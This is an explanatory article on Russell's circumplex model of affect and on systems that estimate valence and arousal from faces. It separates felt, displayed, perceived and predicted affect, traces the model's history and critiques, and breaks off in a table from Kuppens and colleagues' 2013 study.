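# The circumplex model of affect and the automated reading of valence and arousal from faces

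## What is felt, what is shown, what is seen and what a machine predicts

The psychologist James Russell proposed the circumplex model of affect in 1980. It describes a feeling by how pleasant and how activated it is. Contentment is pleasant and calm, rage is unpleasant and highly activated, and other feelings fall in between. Russell wanted to describe how people experience and talk about their feelings, but engineers have also adopted the model, partly because two numbers are convenient for a computer to output. A valence-arousal system takes a photograph or video of a face and returns one number for pleasantness (valence) and one for activation (arousal), such as +0.4 and −0.2. Developers intend software that analyses facial expressions for uses including driver monitoring, health care, teaching, advertising and security.

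The pleasantness in question is usually something other than what the person feels, and describing it requires a few terms that everyday speech does not distinguish.

### The basic terms

Affect is the broadest of these concepts. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review of what facial movements reveal about emotion, defines it as a general property of experience with at least two features, valence and arousal. Affect accompanies every waking moment, so someone waiting for a bus in no particular emotional state still feels slightly good or bad, and more or less awake.

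Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an affective state is, and arousal is how activated it is. In *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, Russell (2003) describes valence as running from agony through a neutral point to ecstasy, and arousal from sleep through drowsiness and alertness to frenetic excitement. Either can change without the other. The review *Urgency Theory in the context of broader emotion theories* gives examples of each combination: elation is pleasant and activated, calm is pleasant and deactivated, anger or distress is unpleasant and activated, and sadness or lethargy is unpleasant and deactivated.

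Core affect is Russell's name for the state that valence and arousal describe, the simple feeling of being well or unwell in mood, energised or drained. He compares it to felt body temperature, which people can notice at any time without having a word for it or knowing its cause. Similarly, a person always has some core affect, and it need not be about anything.

Emotions, by contrast, are usually about something. In Russell's example, Alice meets a bear in the woods, yells, freezes and runs. Her distress is core affect. The episode is fear because she connects the distress with the bear, and because of much else that happens in her thoughts, body and behaviour. Russell stresses that psychologists have no agreed definition of emotion, but *Measuring dynamic emotional experiences in response to media stimuli* (Winkler and Appel, 2024) gives a useful definition of it as a conscious, valenced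 mental response to an object. A mood lasts longer and is more diffuse, like a morning's irritability with no particular target.

An emotion category is a named kind of emotion, such as anger, fear or joy. One category can cover very different situations. Alice speeds to the airport because she is afraid of missing a flight, and buys bonds because she is afraid that share prices will fall. A system that outputs "fear" is therefore performing a different task from one that outputs −0.6 for valence and +0.7 for arousal, even if both process the same face.

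"Facial expression" is the most troublesome term because the word "expression" suggests that the face is revealing an inner state. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* makes this point. Barrett and colleagues use "facial configuration" for a pattern of visible muscle contractions, which they call a facial expression only when someone infers that it expresses an inner state. A displayed expression, in the neutral sense, is the visible movement, whatever caused it.

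The Facial Action Coding System (FACS), which Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978, gives researchers a way to describe facial movement without interpreting it. It breaks movement into action units, each a visible change that particular muscles produce. Action unit 1 is the raising of the inner corners of the eyebrows, and action unit 4 is the lowering of the eyebrows. A coder who records action unit 4 notes that the brows are lowered, but not whether the person is angry, puzzled or squinting to read.

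### A smile at a rude customer

A customer in a clothes shop calls an assistant incompetent. The assistant smiles and offers to look for another size, but she feels tense and angry. A camera films the exchange. Three people later watch the clip without sound and rate how she seems to feel, and a valence-arousal system processes the same clip. The example and the figures below are imaginary, and the scales run from −1 to +1.

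| Quantity | What it is | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Felt affect | The valence and arousal she experiences | Valence −0.6, arousal +0.5 |
| Displayed expression | The visible movements of her face | Lip corners up, brows slightly lowered |
| Perceived affect | The valence and arousal that observers attribute to her | Valence +0.6, +0.4 and −0.1 (average +0.3); arousal +0.2 on average |
| Predicted affect | The valence and arousal that the machine outputs | Valence +0.5, arousal +0.1 |

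A displayed expression has no valence or arousal value of its own. A raised lip corner is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, and a coder can record only its presence and strength. Valence and arousal describe a feeling that a person has or attributes to someone else, and a machine's predictions imitate that attribution.

Smiles like the assistant's are common at work. Employers in customer service often expect staff to show positive emotions and hide negative ones, hoping that customers will buy, come back and speak well of the firm. *Emotional labor as emotion regulation investigated with ecological momentary assessment* describes these display rules and the effort of following them. One way to comply is surface acting, which *Emotional Intelligence Mitigates the Effects of Customer Incivility on Surface Acting* defines as changing the outward signs of emotion without changing the feeling.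 *Emotional Labor*, a study of service work in China, includes an interview account of a waitress who smiles at slow customers while she is anxious and impatient. The other way is deep acting, which means trying to change the feeling so that the right expression follows. If the assistant had told herself that the customer was probably having an awful day, and had come to feel some sympathy, her felt valence might have risen to zero or above with hardly any change in her smile.

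People's ability to make expressions they don't feel has a basis in anatomy. *Faking It Isn't Making It* (Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo, 2025) describes two systems of nerves that move the face, an involuntary one activated by genuine feeling and one under voluntary control. Some patients with neurological damage can smile on request but not spontaneously at something pleasant, while others can smile spontaneously but not on request. In most people the two systems work together, so both may contribute to a given smile.

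An observer who concludes from the smile that the assistant is pleased is making what Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference, from an effect back to its supposed cause. The inference depends on the conditional probability *p*(pleased | smile), which people easily confuse with *p*(smile | pleased). Suppose the assistant enjoys 60 of every 100 encounters and smiles in 57 of them, and dislikes the other 40 and smiles in 36 of those. She smiles in 95% of the encounters she enjoys, but she is pleased in only 61% of the encounters in which she smiles (57 of 93). An observer who guessed "pleased" every time without looking would be right 60% of the time. Assessing the link between feeling and movement therefore means asking both how regularly a feeling brings a particular movement with it and how often the same movement occurs without the feeling.

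**From face to observer.** The three raters cannot observe the assistant's tension. They infer her state from her mouth, her brows and their own ideas about what smiles mean. One of them noticed the lowered brows and gave −0.1. If the sound had been on, her face would have moved in the same way, but all three would have heard the insult and might have rated the smile as forced. A colleague who has worked beside her for years might have recognised the forced smile from the same movements, even without sound.

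Perceived affect is also distinct from what observers feel. *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception* (2026), which deals with social media posts and not faces, distinguishes the reader's impression of the author's emotion from the reader's own emotional response to the post. Likewise, a rater may see contentment in the shop clip while feeling bored. Research on perceived affect needs to establish how far observers agree with one another and what besides the face influences their ratings. Dawel and colleagues argue that researchers should describe high agreement between perceivers as "consensus" and reserve "accuracy" for a match between the perceiver's reading and the emotion the person really has.

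**From observer to machine.** Developers typically train a valence-arousal system on faces that observers have rated. Given a new face, the system predicts roughly the rating that such observers would have given. It can be wrong for reasons unrelated to feelings, such as poor light, a turned head, a hand over the mouth, or a shortage of similar faces in the training data. Accuracy at this step means how closely the output matches human ratings for faces and settings outside the training data.

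In the example, the machine's valence of +0.5 is 0.2 away from the observers' average and 1.1 away from what the assistant feels. A published score from a test against observers' ratings reflects only the 0.2 difference. A system that matched the observers' average perfectly would output +0.3, which is still 0.9 away from her feeling. If a shadow across her brow had led the system to output −0.5, the test would count that as a large error, even though it is close to what she feels.

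The machine's number can be taken as a measure of the assistant's feelings only to the extent that the output matches the observers' impression, that impression follows from the face, and the face, in this setting, reflects the feeling. Whether and how far the last condition holds has long been disputed.

### What the systems estimate, and how companies have described them

Recent technical work is fairly explicit about the target. Georgiou, Psiris and colleagues (2026), in *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era*, survey 167 studies and count valence-arousal estimation as one of six tasks within facial expression recognition, defining its values "as perceived from the face". They reserve another name, facial affect recognition, for attempts to infer a state that nobody can observe directly, such as felt emotion, pain or depression, usually with help from other signals and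 from context. On their account what separates the two fields is the thing inferred. The form of the output doesn't settle it, so a valence of +0.5 can belong to either. (They treat what the face displays and what annotators see in it as one target. The shop example is a reason to keep those apart, since one display drew three different ratings.)

*The Emotion-Memory Link* (2025) describes the usual practice in affective computing, the branch of computer science concerned with human affect. A hired annotator watches videos of participants and labels the arousal and valence of their behaviour. Because the annotator judges from the outside, the labels can miss emotions that participants don't express or whose expression social norms have altered.

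A model's score can depend on whose description of an emotion it is compared with. *I'm Not Mad, Just Focused* (2026) used a vision-language model, an AI system that takes images and produces text, to describe the emotions of people working with a robot, and measured how similar its wording was to human descriptions. The average similarity was 0.860 with outside annotators' descriptions and, in a second study, 0.693 with the participants' own accounts of how they had felt. The comparison is loose, since the figures come from different studies and the participants gave their accounts only after the robot had finished handing things over. Still, one would expect a lower similarity to the participants' accounts, because the model, like the annotators, could judge only from appearances.

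Companies have often promised to detect feelings themselves. Barrett and colleagues (2019) cite Microsoft's promise that its Emotion API, a service for software developers, would detect from video images what an individual is feeling. In August 2019 Amazon announced that Rekognition, its image-analysis service, had improved its "emotion detection" and could now detect fear (The Next Web, *Amazon says its facial recognition tech can now detect fear*, 2019). Both products output emotion categories rather than valence and arousal, but the claims rely on the same inference from face to feeling. Amazon has since become more careful. On its current reference page for this part of Rekognition, *Emotion*, the company tells developers that the output "is not a determination of the person’s internal emotional state" and that they should not use it as one. Its example is a person who puts on a sad face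 without being sad.

### How anyone knows what is felt

Checking any of this requires a measure of felt affect. Barrett and colleagues note that self-report is the measure of emotion scientists most often compare with facial movements. In *An integrative psychophysiological approach for emotional assessment in outdoor urban settings*, for example, participants moved a cursor along two on-screen sliders, one from displeasure to pleasure and the other from deactivation to activation. The ends were marked with icons instead of words, and an application converted the cursor positions into numbers.

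Instruments that measure the body do not directly measure what a person feels. Winkler and Appel treat experience, physiology and behaviour as separate components of emotion, none of which is a direct measure of another. Skin conductance, the change in the skin's electrical properties as a person sweats, follows the body's arousal well but does not distinguish delight from dread. It also responds to novelty, effort on a task and deep breathing. In the studies that Barrett and colleagues review, blood pressure in anger may rise, fall or stay the same.

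Self-report still has weaknesses. It depends on people judging their own state, and often on putting that state into words, which people with alexithymia find difficult and may be unable to do. A person can also be in an emotional state without being aware of it. A question asked during an experience interrupts and alters it, while one asked afterwards relies on memory, which the person may have tidied. Winkler and Appel add that one overall rating can hide how feelings changed over time. For example, a film that gets steadily more upsetting and one that gets steadily less so may get the same score. People also have reasons to shade their answers. The shop assistant might move the slider to −0.6 for a university researcher and to +0.2 on a form that her manager will read.

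One substitute is to infer the feeling from the situation, so that anyone who has watched a sad film clip counts as sad, but Dawel and colleagues object that not everyone reacts the same way to the same event. Another is to ask observers what the person felt. This measures perceived affect instead of felt affect, so a study that then compares the result with other observers' ratings tests whether observers agree with each other. Barrett and colleagues argue that every available measure of an emotional state depends to some degree on human inference, so a scientist can never be certain that the emotion under study was present.

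People may report valence and arousal slightly more reliably than emotion categories. Core affect, as Russell defines it, is consciously accessible, but its causes often are not. The assistant can probably say that she feels bad and wound up. She is less likely to be right that the customer caused this, because the tension may have been building all week.

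## The circumplex model: feelings arranged by pleasantness and activation

Russell offered his circle as a model of feelings, but psychologists had first drawn one like it to describe how people misread faces.

### Faces that people confuse

People who try to name the emotion in a photograph of a face make some mistakes more often than others. In 1938 the psychologist Robert Woodworth used such mistakes from earlier research to put facial expressions on a single scale from 1 to 6. According to the textbook chapter *Dimensional Models*, the scale began with love, happiness and mirth and ended with contempt, with surprise, fear, anger and disgust in between.

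In 1941 Harold Schlosberg asked people to sort 200 facial expressions into six groups by similarity, and they tended to put happy and contemptuous faces, which were at opposite ends of the scale, in the same group. *Dimensional Models* explains that he therefore bent the scale into a circle, which made happiness and contempt neighbours. In 1952 he described the circle with two axes. One ran from pleasant to unpleasant, and the other ran from attention, where he put surprise and fear, to rejection, where he put disgust and contempt.

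Schlosberg's circle was therefore a model of perceived affect. It summarised which expressions observers confused, not what the people in the photographs felt. It also lacked an arousal axis. In 1954 Schlosberg added a third dimension, from sleep to tension, but Russell's *A Circumplex Model of Affect* (1980) describes later experiments in which two dimensions were enough. When Abelson and Sermat asked people in 1962 how similar pairs of faces were, the two dimensions of the answers were pleasantness and a blend of attention–rejection and sleep–tension. In a 1975 study of emotional voices, attention–rejection and sleep–tension correlated at 0.85, so listeners barely distinguished them.

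### What Russell proposed

As an undergraduate research assistant, Russell was trying to describe the moods that rooms, streets and landscapes create, and he wanted something handier than a list of hundreds of emotions. In Emotion Researcher's *An Interview With Andrea Scarantino (October 2016)* (2016), he recalls drawing a circle on his office chalkboard, with similar emotions close together and opposite ones far apart, guided only by his own intuitions. He returned to the idea at the University of British Columbia, where his colleague Jerry Wiggins was interested in the circumplex as a mathematical model of personality traits.

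Most psychologists at the time instead treated feelings such as sadness, anxiety, anger and elation as independent of one another. Researchers had asked people to rate their moods and had applied factor analysis, a technique for finding a few underlying quantities behind many correlated ratings. They typically found between six and twelve such quantities. If these were independent, knowing that someone was very sad would give no clue to how elated they were.

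Russell made three claims against this view:

- **Two dimensions.** Pleasure–displeasure and degree of arousal account for most of the differences between feelings.
- **Bipolarity.** Each dimension runs from one state through a neutral point to its opposite, so moving towards pleasure means moving away from misery.
- **Circular order.** Words for feelings spread around the edge of the space instead of clustering near the axes.

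Eight words mark positions around the circle. Going anticlockwise from the right, they are pleasure (0°), excitement (45°), arousal (90°), distress (135°), misery (180°), depression (225°), sleepiness (270°) and contentment (315°). Excitement, for example, is an equal mixture of pleasure and arousal, and its opposite, depression, is an equal mixture of displeasure and sleepiness.

### The studies with words

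Russell asked 36 students to place the eight words around a circle so that opposite feelings faced each other and similar feelings lay close together. Ten produced exactly the order he had predicted, ignoring starting point and direction. Even if students had paired all the opposites correctly, 24 orders would still have been possible, so guessing among them would have produced one or two matches. To score everyone, Russell counted the steps between each pair of words on a student's circle, from one for neighbours to four for opposites, and correlated these 28 distances with his predicted ones. The correlations ranged from .19 to 1.00, with a median of .80. The instructions imposed the circle, so the result supports the order of the words but not the circular shape.

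Before this task, the same students had sorted 28 words for feelings into the eight categories, and Russell converted the results into angles. For the word "happy", 21 students chose pleasure, 8 excitement, 2 arousal and 5 contentment. If each choice is treated as a step of length 1 in the direction of its category, the steps together end 30.2 units to the right of the starting point and 4.1 units above it. The direction from start to end is 7.8°, the angle Russell reports for "happy". The straight-line distance from start to end, divided by the 36 steps, is 0.85. This ratio measures how much the students agreed, and would be 1 if they had all picked the same category. Across the 28 words it ranged from 0.71 to 0.97.

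An angle gives a valence and an arousal through its cosine and sine. On a circle of radius 1:

valence = cos θ, arousal = sin θ

| Word | Angle | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 7.8° | +0.99 | +0.14 |
| Excited | 48.6° | +0.66 | +0.75 |
| Tense | 92.8° | −0.05 | +1.00 |
| Miserable | 188.7° | −0.99 | −0.15 |
| Calm | 316.2° | +0.72 | −0.69 |

"Excited" and "calm" are almost equally pleasant and differ mainly in arousal. "Tense" comes out nearly neutral in valence, which seems odd for a word that usually describes something unpleasant.

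Valence and arousal can also be converted back into an angle. The shop assistant who smiled at a rude customer felt −0.6 in valence and +0.5 in arousal, which lies at 140°, close to distress. The machine's estimate of +0.5 and +0.1 lies at 11°, close to "happy". Both points are inside the circle, and the machine's is about half-way out from the centre. Russell expected moderate feelings to fall nearer the middle, with a neutral state at the centre, so he thought a disk or a wheel would be a better image than a circle.

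Russell's next method, unlike the earlier tasks, did not have the eight categories built in. He recruited 34 students who had never taken a psychology course, in case the earlier group had learned the answer in class, and asked them to sort the 28 words by similarity into 4 groups, then 7, 10 and 13. He scored two words as more similar the more often students put them together, and gave more weight to sharing one of 13 groups than one of 4.

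He then applied multidimensional scaling, which places the words as points so that similar words lie close together. A number called stress measures how poorly the distances between the points fit the similarities. It was .288 in one dimension, .073 in two and .053 in three. Adding a dimension never raises stress, so the number of dimensions is chosen by finding where the improvement becomes small, which here was after two. In two dimensions, the words formed a rough circle, in much the same order as before.

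For comparison, Russell plotted the same words using direct ratings of pleasure and arousal that at least 27 people had given each word. Pleasure and arousal ratings were almost uncorrelated across the 28 words (r = .03). All three maps were nearly identical, with each accounting for 94% or 95% of the variance in the others.

### Reports of actual feelings

Participants in these studies judged words, but in Russell's remaining study 343 students reported their own feelings, rating how accurately each of 518 adjectives described how they had felt so far that day. He analysed the same 28 words, with synonyms for two that were missing from the list. Principal components analysis finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures as much of the variance as possible, then the next best combination, and so on. Two components captured 45.8% of the variance, and five captured 58.9%. When Russell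 plotted the words on the two largest, they again formed roughly the same circle, although "sad", "gloomy" and "depressed" moved towards the horizontal axis, which means they were less strongly associated with low activation as feelings than as concepts.

The two components left more than half of the variance unexplained. Some of that was noise, because a single adjective is an unreliable measure. Russell estimated that a single-item scale would have had a reliability (the consistency of its scores, from 0 to 1) of .51 for pleasure and .32 for arousal. When he used separate, longer scales of pleasure and arousal to predict how strongly people endorsed each adjective, the correlations ranged from .22 to .62, which means the two dimensions explained between 5% and 38% of the variance.

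The five components looked rather like the old lists of separate emotions. Russell labelled them happy–sad, tense–relaxed, sleepy, angry and alarmed. When he ran the analysis again on those five, two dimensions explained 70.3% of their variance, so the components were not independent. This is good evidence against a large set of unrelated moods. But anger still had its own component, which is a reason to doubt that pleasure and arousal fully describe it.

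### Why the axes can turn

A circumplex specifies how feelings relate to one another, but not which axes to use. In an ideal circumplex, the correlation between two feelings is the cosine of the angle between them. "Happy" and "excited" are 40.8° apart, so their ideal correlation is .76. Feelings at right angles are uncorrelated, and opposite feelings have a correlation of −1.

Turning both axes anticlockwise by 45° reduces every word's angle by 45°. "Excited" moves to 3.6°, with coordinates (+1.00, +0.06), and "calm" moves to 271.2°, with coordinates (+0.02, −1.00). The horizontal axis now runs from depression to excitement and the vertical axis from contentment to distress. "Happy" and "excited" are still 40.8° apart, and the distances between all the other words are also unchanged. Because the correlations depend only on those distances, we cannot tell from them which axes are right. Russell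 used this to reconcile his results with a 1975 study that found dimensions of depression–elation and contentment–discontentment, which he read as his own axes turned by 45°. Psychologists who prefer other axes, such as tension and energy, can accept the same circle.

### From the circle to core affect

Fear and anger are both unpleasant and highly activated, so they lie close together on the circle. In his 2003 paper, Russell conceded that the 1980 model could not adequately explain how fear, anger, jealousy and shame differ, or how observers tell them apart. In the theory that he and the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett had been developing since the late 1990s, the circle describes only core affect, and an emotion is core affect combined with other components.

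*Affect as a Psychological Primitive* (Barrett and Bliss-Moreau, 2009) traces the idea to Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, who argued in the 1890s that simple feelings become emotions when they combine with ideas. Wundt also thought that displeasure came in many varieties. He rejected the view that a toothache, an intellectual failure and a tragedy all feel the same, though all three might have the same place on a valence scale.

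Alice's meeting with the bear shows how Russell builds an emotion from parts:

1. The bear steps onto the path, and Alice perceives it as upsetting. Russell calls this property of the bear its affective quality.
2. Her core affect changes from calm to distress.
3. She attributes the change to the bear. Without this step she would simply be in a bad mood.
4. She appraises the situation: what the bear may do, what she stands to lose, what she can do about it.
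5. She acts, and her face, voice and heart rate change. Some of these changes come from core affect, and others prepare her to run or help her recover.
6. She may notice that all this resembles what she calls fear, and so experience herself as afraid.

Anger could involve the same core affect with a different attribution, appraisal and action. The parts need not occur in this order, and some can be missing.

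In Russell's account, the parts of Alice's reaction, such as yelling and running, each have their own causes, whereas the everyday view is that fear causes them all. "Fear" is the name people give to a familiar-looking combination of these parts, much as they pick out the Big Dipper among stars that have no special connection with one another. If he is right, the parts of an emotion should be only loosely correlated, and no facial movement should be unique to fear or to any other emotion.

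The attribution can also be wrong. Someone who is cheerful for an unrelated reason may conclude that a meal was better than it was. Russell cites an experiment by Winkielman, Berridge and Wilbarger, who changed people's core affect with images shown too briefly to notice. The change sometimes appeared as a mood and sometimes as a liking for a drink. People can also perceive an affective quality without feeling it. A depressed patient may agree that a sunset is beautiful and feel no better for seeing it. The patient's rating would then describe the sunset accurately but would not measure the patient's felt affect.

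### Two systems in the brain?

Posner, Russell and Peterson proposed in *The circumplex model of affect* (2005) that every affective state arises from two independent brain systems, one for valence and one for arousal, and that thinking then turns the result into a particular emotion.

For valence they pointed to the mesolimbic dopamine system, which runs from the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, deep in the front of the brain. Animals and people will keep electrically stimulating parts of this reward circuitry even at the risk of starving. For arousal they pointed to the reticular formation, a brainstem network that regulates alertness, and to its connections with the thalamus and the amygdala. Damage to this network on both sides of the brain can cause coma. They attributed interpretation mainly to the prefrontal cortex. In their example, a lottery winner feels pleasure and high arousal,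 and the prefrontal cortex combines these with memories of being poor and expectations of being rich to produce joy. Likewise, a drop on a roller coaster and a skid in a car may produce much the same bodily response, which one person experiences as a thrill and another as terror.

Posner and colleagues used this theory to explain why brain-imaging studies of emotion had disagreed. Researchers often measure fear by subtracting the brain activity of people looking at household objects from that of people looking at a snake. But household objects may be boring, and boredom is unpleasant too. The subtraction could remove part of the valence response and leave mainly arousal, which the researcher would mistake for fear.

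The evidence for a separate valence system is weaker than the theory requires. Posner and colleagues acknowledged that activity in the ventral striatum, the region that includes the nucleus accumbens, also rises when people expect something unpleasant. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau argue that this region directs attention to surprising or important events that call for effort, whether good or bad, rather than registering reward as such. In rats, the same cells there can respond to reward in one setting and threat in another. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau also think the amygdala responds to uncertainty about what something will bring. They still regard core affect as basic, but they attribute it to shifting groups of neurons across a wide network. Valence and arousal may therefore describe feelings well even if each does not have its own brain system.

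### Feelings, or concepts of feelings?

Three of Russell's four studies dealt with the meanings of words, and in the fourth people used words to describe themselves. A sceptic could say that "happy" and "delighted" go together in self-reports because they mean nearly the same thing, and that the circle describes English vocabulary rather than feelings. Psychologists had already had this argument about personality. Some held that the apparent structure of traits came from the concepts of the people filling in the questionnaires.

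Russell accepted much of the premise in 1980. He argued that people become aware of a feeling only after interpreting it, and that they interpret it with the same mental map they use for other people's faces and for words. Reporting one's own feeling would then be like labelling a photograph of a face. On this argument, the circle describes both concepts and experience, because the concepts shape the experience before anyone reports it.

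Self-reports seem to reflect more than word meanings. Pleasure and arousal were unrelated across the 28 words, but the students' scores for their own pleasure and arousal correlated at .36. Russell's explanation was that some combinations occur more often in life than others. If people are delighted more often than tranquil, and bored more often than angry, pleasure and arousal will tend to rise and fall together even though they are distinct ideas. He compared them to mental age and weight, which are different things that increase together in children. The pattern of feelings people experience can therefore differ from the circle of word meanings, as it did slightly in his data.

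By 2003 Russell had changed his position, describing core affect as something that can exist before anyone labels or interprets it. On this view, the circle describes feeling itself, and concepts enter only when a person recognises an emotion. This is a stronger claim than the one he made in 1980, and having people sort words cannot test it. Some of the support is physiological. Posner and colleagues review studies in which skin conductance rose with rated arousal, and activity in the muscles that pull the brows together rose with rated unpleasantness. These measurements do not depend on vocabulary, but the ratings they were compared with do.

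Language models offer a different kind of check because they learn from text. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 2 27B trained only to predict text. He fed it 205,200 short stories, each about one of 171 emotions, and averaged the model's internal activity for each emotion. The largest component of the differences between emotions correlated with human ratings of pleasure at r = 0.72, and the next largest correlated with ratings of arousal at 0.67. The arousal result disappeared in earlier layers of the network and in an analysis of only the 45 emotions that had human ratings, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found a circular arrangement of emotions in three other models. They had fitted the axes to the models'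 own valence and arousal ratings of emotion words, which makes such an arrangement more likely but does not guarantee it. For 44,728 separate English words, positions on these axes correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence but only 0.23 for arousal. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) also reports that models' representations of emotion words in two languages are organised by valence and arousal.

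If a system can learn something close to the circle from text, then writing about emotions must contain most of the information needed to draw it. Finding the circle in people's judgements of words is therefore weak evidence that feelings themselves have that structure. It is not evidence against the idea either, because people write about feelings they have had, and their language may reflect the structure of those feelings. The poorer results for arousal could mean that text contains less information about it or, as Sun and colleagues suggest, that a word on its own does not describe the situation that would show how activated someone is. Testing whether felt affect is two-dimensional requires measurements that do not rely on words, or self-reports that predict such measurements.

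## Whether two dimensions are the right ones, and enough

Few psychologists deny that pleasantness and activation are important features of feeling. Critics of Russell's circle variously object that it has the wrong axes, that pleasant and unpleasant feelings are not opposites, that arousal depends on valence, or that two numbers leave out too much. These objections are independent, and each has different consequences for a system that reduces a face to a valence score and an arousal score.

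### Other axes for the same circle

In 1985 the psychologists David Watson and Auke Tellegen proposed a circle much like Russell's, with its main axes along the diagonals. They called the axis from excited to sluggish "positive affect" and the axis from distressed to relaxed "negative affect". *There is no happiness in positive affect* (2024), a review of how psychologists have used this model, recounts that Watson and his colleagues renamed the axes "positive activation" and "negative activation" in 1999, because the old names didn't convey that both involve being activated.

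Converting from one pair of axes to the other takes a sum and a difference:

positive activation = (valence + arousal) / √2

negative activation = (arousal − valence) / √2

Valence and arousal have equal weight in both formulas, so the new axes lie 45° from the old ones. The table gives the results for some of Russell's words and for the shop assistant who smiled at a rude customer.

| State | Valence | Arousal | Positive activation | Negative activation |
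|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | +0.66 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +0.06 |
| Happy | +0.99 | +0.14 | +0.80 | −0.60 |
| Calm | +0.72 | −0.69 | +0.02 | −1.00 |
| Miserable | −0.99 | −0.15 | −0.81 | +0.59 |
| The shop assistant | −0.60 | +0.50 | −0.07 | +0.78 |

"Excited" is almost pure positive activation, while "happy" combines high positive and low negative activation. Valence and arousal can be converted to positive and negative activation and back without losing information, so a machine that outputs valence and arousal has in effect output positive and negative activation too.

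The remaining disagreement is about causes. Watson and his colleagues came to regard positive and negative activation as two biological systems, each defined by its high end. On this view, being relaxed is merely the absence of negative activation. For Russell, calm is as real a state as distress. Both sets of axes fit the same correlations between feelings, so the evidence would have to come from elsewhere, for instance from a drug that changed one activation but not the other.

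The choice of axes also affects measurement. Psychologists often measure felt affect with the Positive and Negative Affect Schedule (PANAS), a 1988 questionnaire built on Watson and Tellegen's axes. If a developer tests a system's valence estimates against people's positive affect scores on this questionnaire, even a perfect estimate would correlate with those scores at only 0.71 in an ideal circumplex. This is the cosine of 45°, the angle between the valence and positive affect axes.

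Psychologists themselves get this wrong. *There is no happiness in positive affect* examines a random sample of 140 empirical articles from 14 journals. Over half of those that relied on the rotated model showed signs of using "positive affect" to mean all pleasant feelings and "negative affect" to mean all unpleasant ones. Anyone who uses the terms this way will read "positive and negative affect are independent" as "happiness and sadness are independent". Watson and Tellegen held that happiness and sadness are opposites, and that excitement and distress vary independently.

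### Feeling good and bad at once

A more direct challenge to bipolarity came from John Cacioppo and Gary Berntson, who proposed in 1994 that positive and negative feeling are separable and can occur together. In 2001 Jeff Larsen, Peter McGraw and Cacioppo looked for such mixtures where they seemed most likely. They surveyed people who had just watched *Life Is Beautiful*, in which a father uses jokes and games to hide the horror of a concentration camp from his son. They also surveyed students moving out of their dormitories and students on their graduation day. In ordinary situations most people reported feeling either happy or sad, but in these bittersweet ones many reported both.

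Those people might have been switching quickly between the two feelings, or might have reported both only because the questionnaire asked about both. Larsen and McGraw tested these explanations in 2011. In three studies, participants reported their happiness and sadness continuously while they watched a film clip, and they reported more simultaneous mixtures during a bittersweet clip than during a control clip. In three more, participants answered open-ended questions about their feelings, and mixed feelings were again more common after the bittersweet clip. The pattern held even among people who had not believed that anyone could feel happy and sad at once.

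Russell and James Carroll had already defended bipolarity in 1999 against a different kind of evidence. Researchers had often found only weak negative correlations between ratings of pleasant and unpleasant feelings, and had concluded that the two were independent. Russell and Carroll replied that perfect opposites need not correlate at −1, because the expected correlation depends on the answer scales.

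Suppose each person has a single valence, *x*, which follows a bell curve centred on neutral with a standard deviation of 1. A questionnaire has one scale from "not at all happy" to "extremely happy" and another from "not at all sad" to "extremely sad". Someone with a positive *x* answers *x* on the first scale and 0 on the second, and someone with a negative *x* answers 0 on the first and −*x* on the second. One answer is always 0, so the product of the two is always 0. The average answer on each scale is 0.40, so the covariance is 0 − 0.40², or −0.16. Each scale's variance is 0.50 − 0.16, or 0.34. The correlation is −0.16/0.34, about −0.47, even though happiness and sadness are exact opposites in this example. If each scale has a reliability of 0.7, random error weakens the correlation further, to −0.33.

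This argument explains away much of the older evidence, but not the bittersweet film. In the example, nobody scores above 0 on both scales at once, whereas Larsen and McGraw's participants reported doing so. Russell's later distinction between core affect and perceived affective quality allows a different explanation. A new graduate might see the degree as happy and the parting from friends as sad while having just one overall level of pleasantness at any moment. This explanation is hard to test because the main evidence for either account is the graduate's own report, and people may be unable to say whether they are describing their own feelings or the qualities they see in events. Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo concluded only that mixed feelings can occur and that experience may typically be bipolar, so a single valence number is probably good enough most of the time.

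A single valence score can mislead because it does not distinguish strong mixed feelings from the absence of any strong feeling. A father crying and smiling at his daughter's wedding may score near 0, and so may a man waiting for a bus.

### Does arousal depend on valence?

Russell drew valence and arousal at right angles, and his 1980 ratings of words showed almost no correlation between them. But a correlation measures only straight-line relations. If someone's arousal is 1 at a valence of −1, 0 at 0, and 1 at +1, the correlation is zero even though valence determines arousal exactly.

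The most thorough test comes from Kuppens, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2013), in *The Relation Between Valence and Arousal in Subjective Experience*. Russell and Barrett were the other two authors, so the circle's defenders were testing one of its main assumptions. The paper compares six possible relations that earlier writers had proposed or taken for granted:

- **Independence.** Valence gives no information about arousal.
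- **A rising line.** Feelings run from gloomy and sluggish to happy and excited.
- **A falling line.** Feelings run from tense to serene, as in Freud's idea that pleasure comes from the release of tension.
- **A symmetrical V.** Arousal is simply the strength of a feeling, whether good or bad.
- **A lopsided V.** Arousal rises in both directions from neutral, but the two arms differ in steepness or starting point.
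- **An upside-down V.** People feel best at medium arousal, and worse with either more or less.

Several of these fit into a single equation:

arousal = *b*₀ + *b*₁|valence| + *b*₂*P* + *b*₃*P*|valence|

*P* is 1 for a pleasant state and 0 otherwise. The slope of the unpleasant arm is *b*₁, the slope of the pleasant arm is *b*₁ + *b*₃, and *b*₂ allows a jump at neutral. If *b*₁, *b*₂ and *b*₃ are all 0, arousal does not depend on valence. Kuppens and colleagues also fitted straight lines, a smooth curve with no fixed shape, and models that predicted valence from arousal. They chose among the models with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that favours a close fit and penalises each extra coefficient.

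They applied the models to eight sets of self-reports, mostly from students:

| What people rated | Number of people | Best relation | Variance in arousal explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 956 emotional photographs (average ratings) | About 100 per photograph | V, steeper on the unpleasant side | 34% |
| Their feelings at that moment | 1,331 | V, steeper on the pleasant side | 6% |
| Their most recent emotion, from memory | 1,417 | V, steeper on the pleasant side | 8% |
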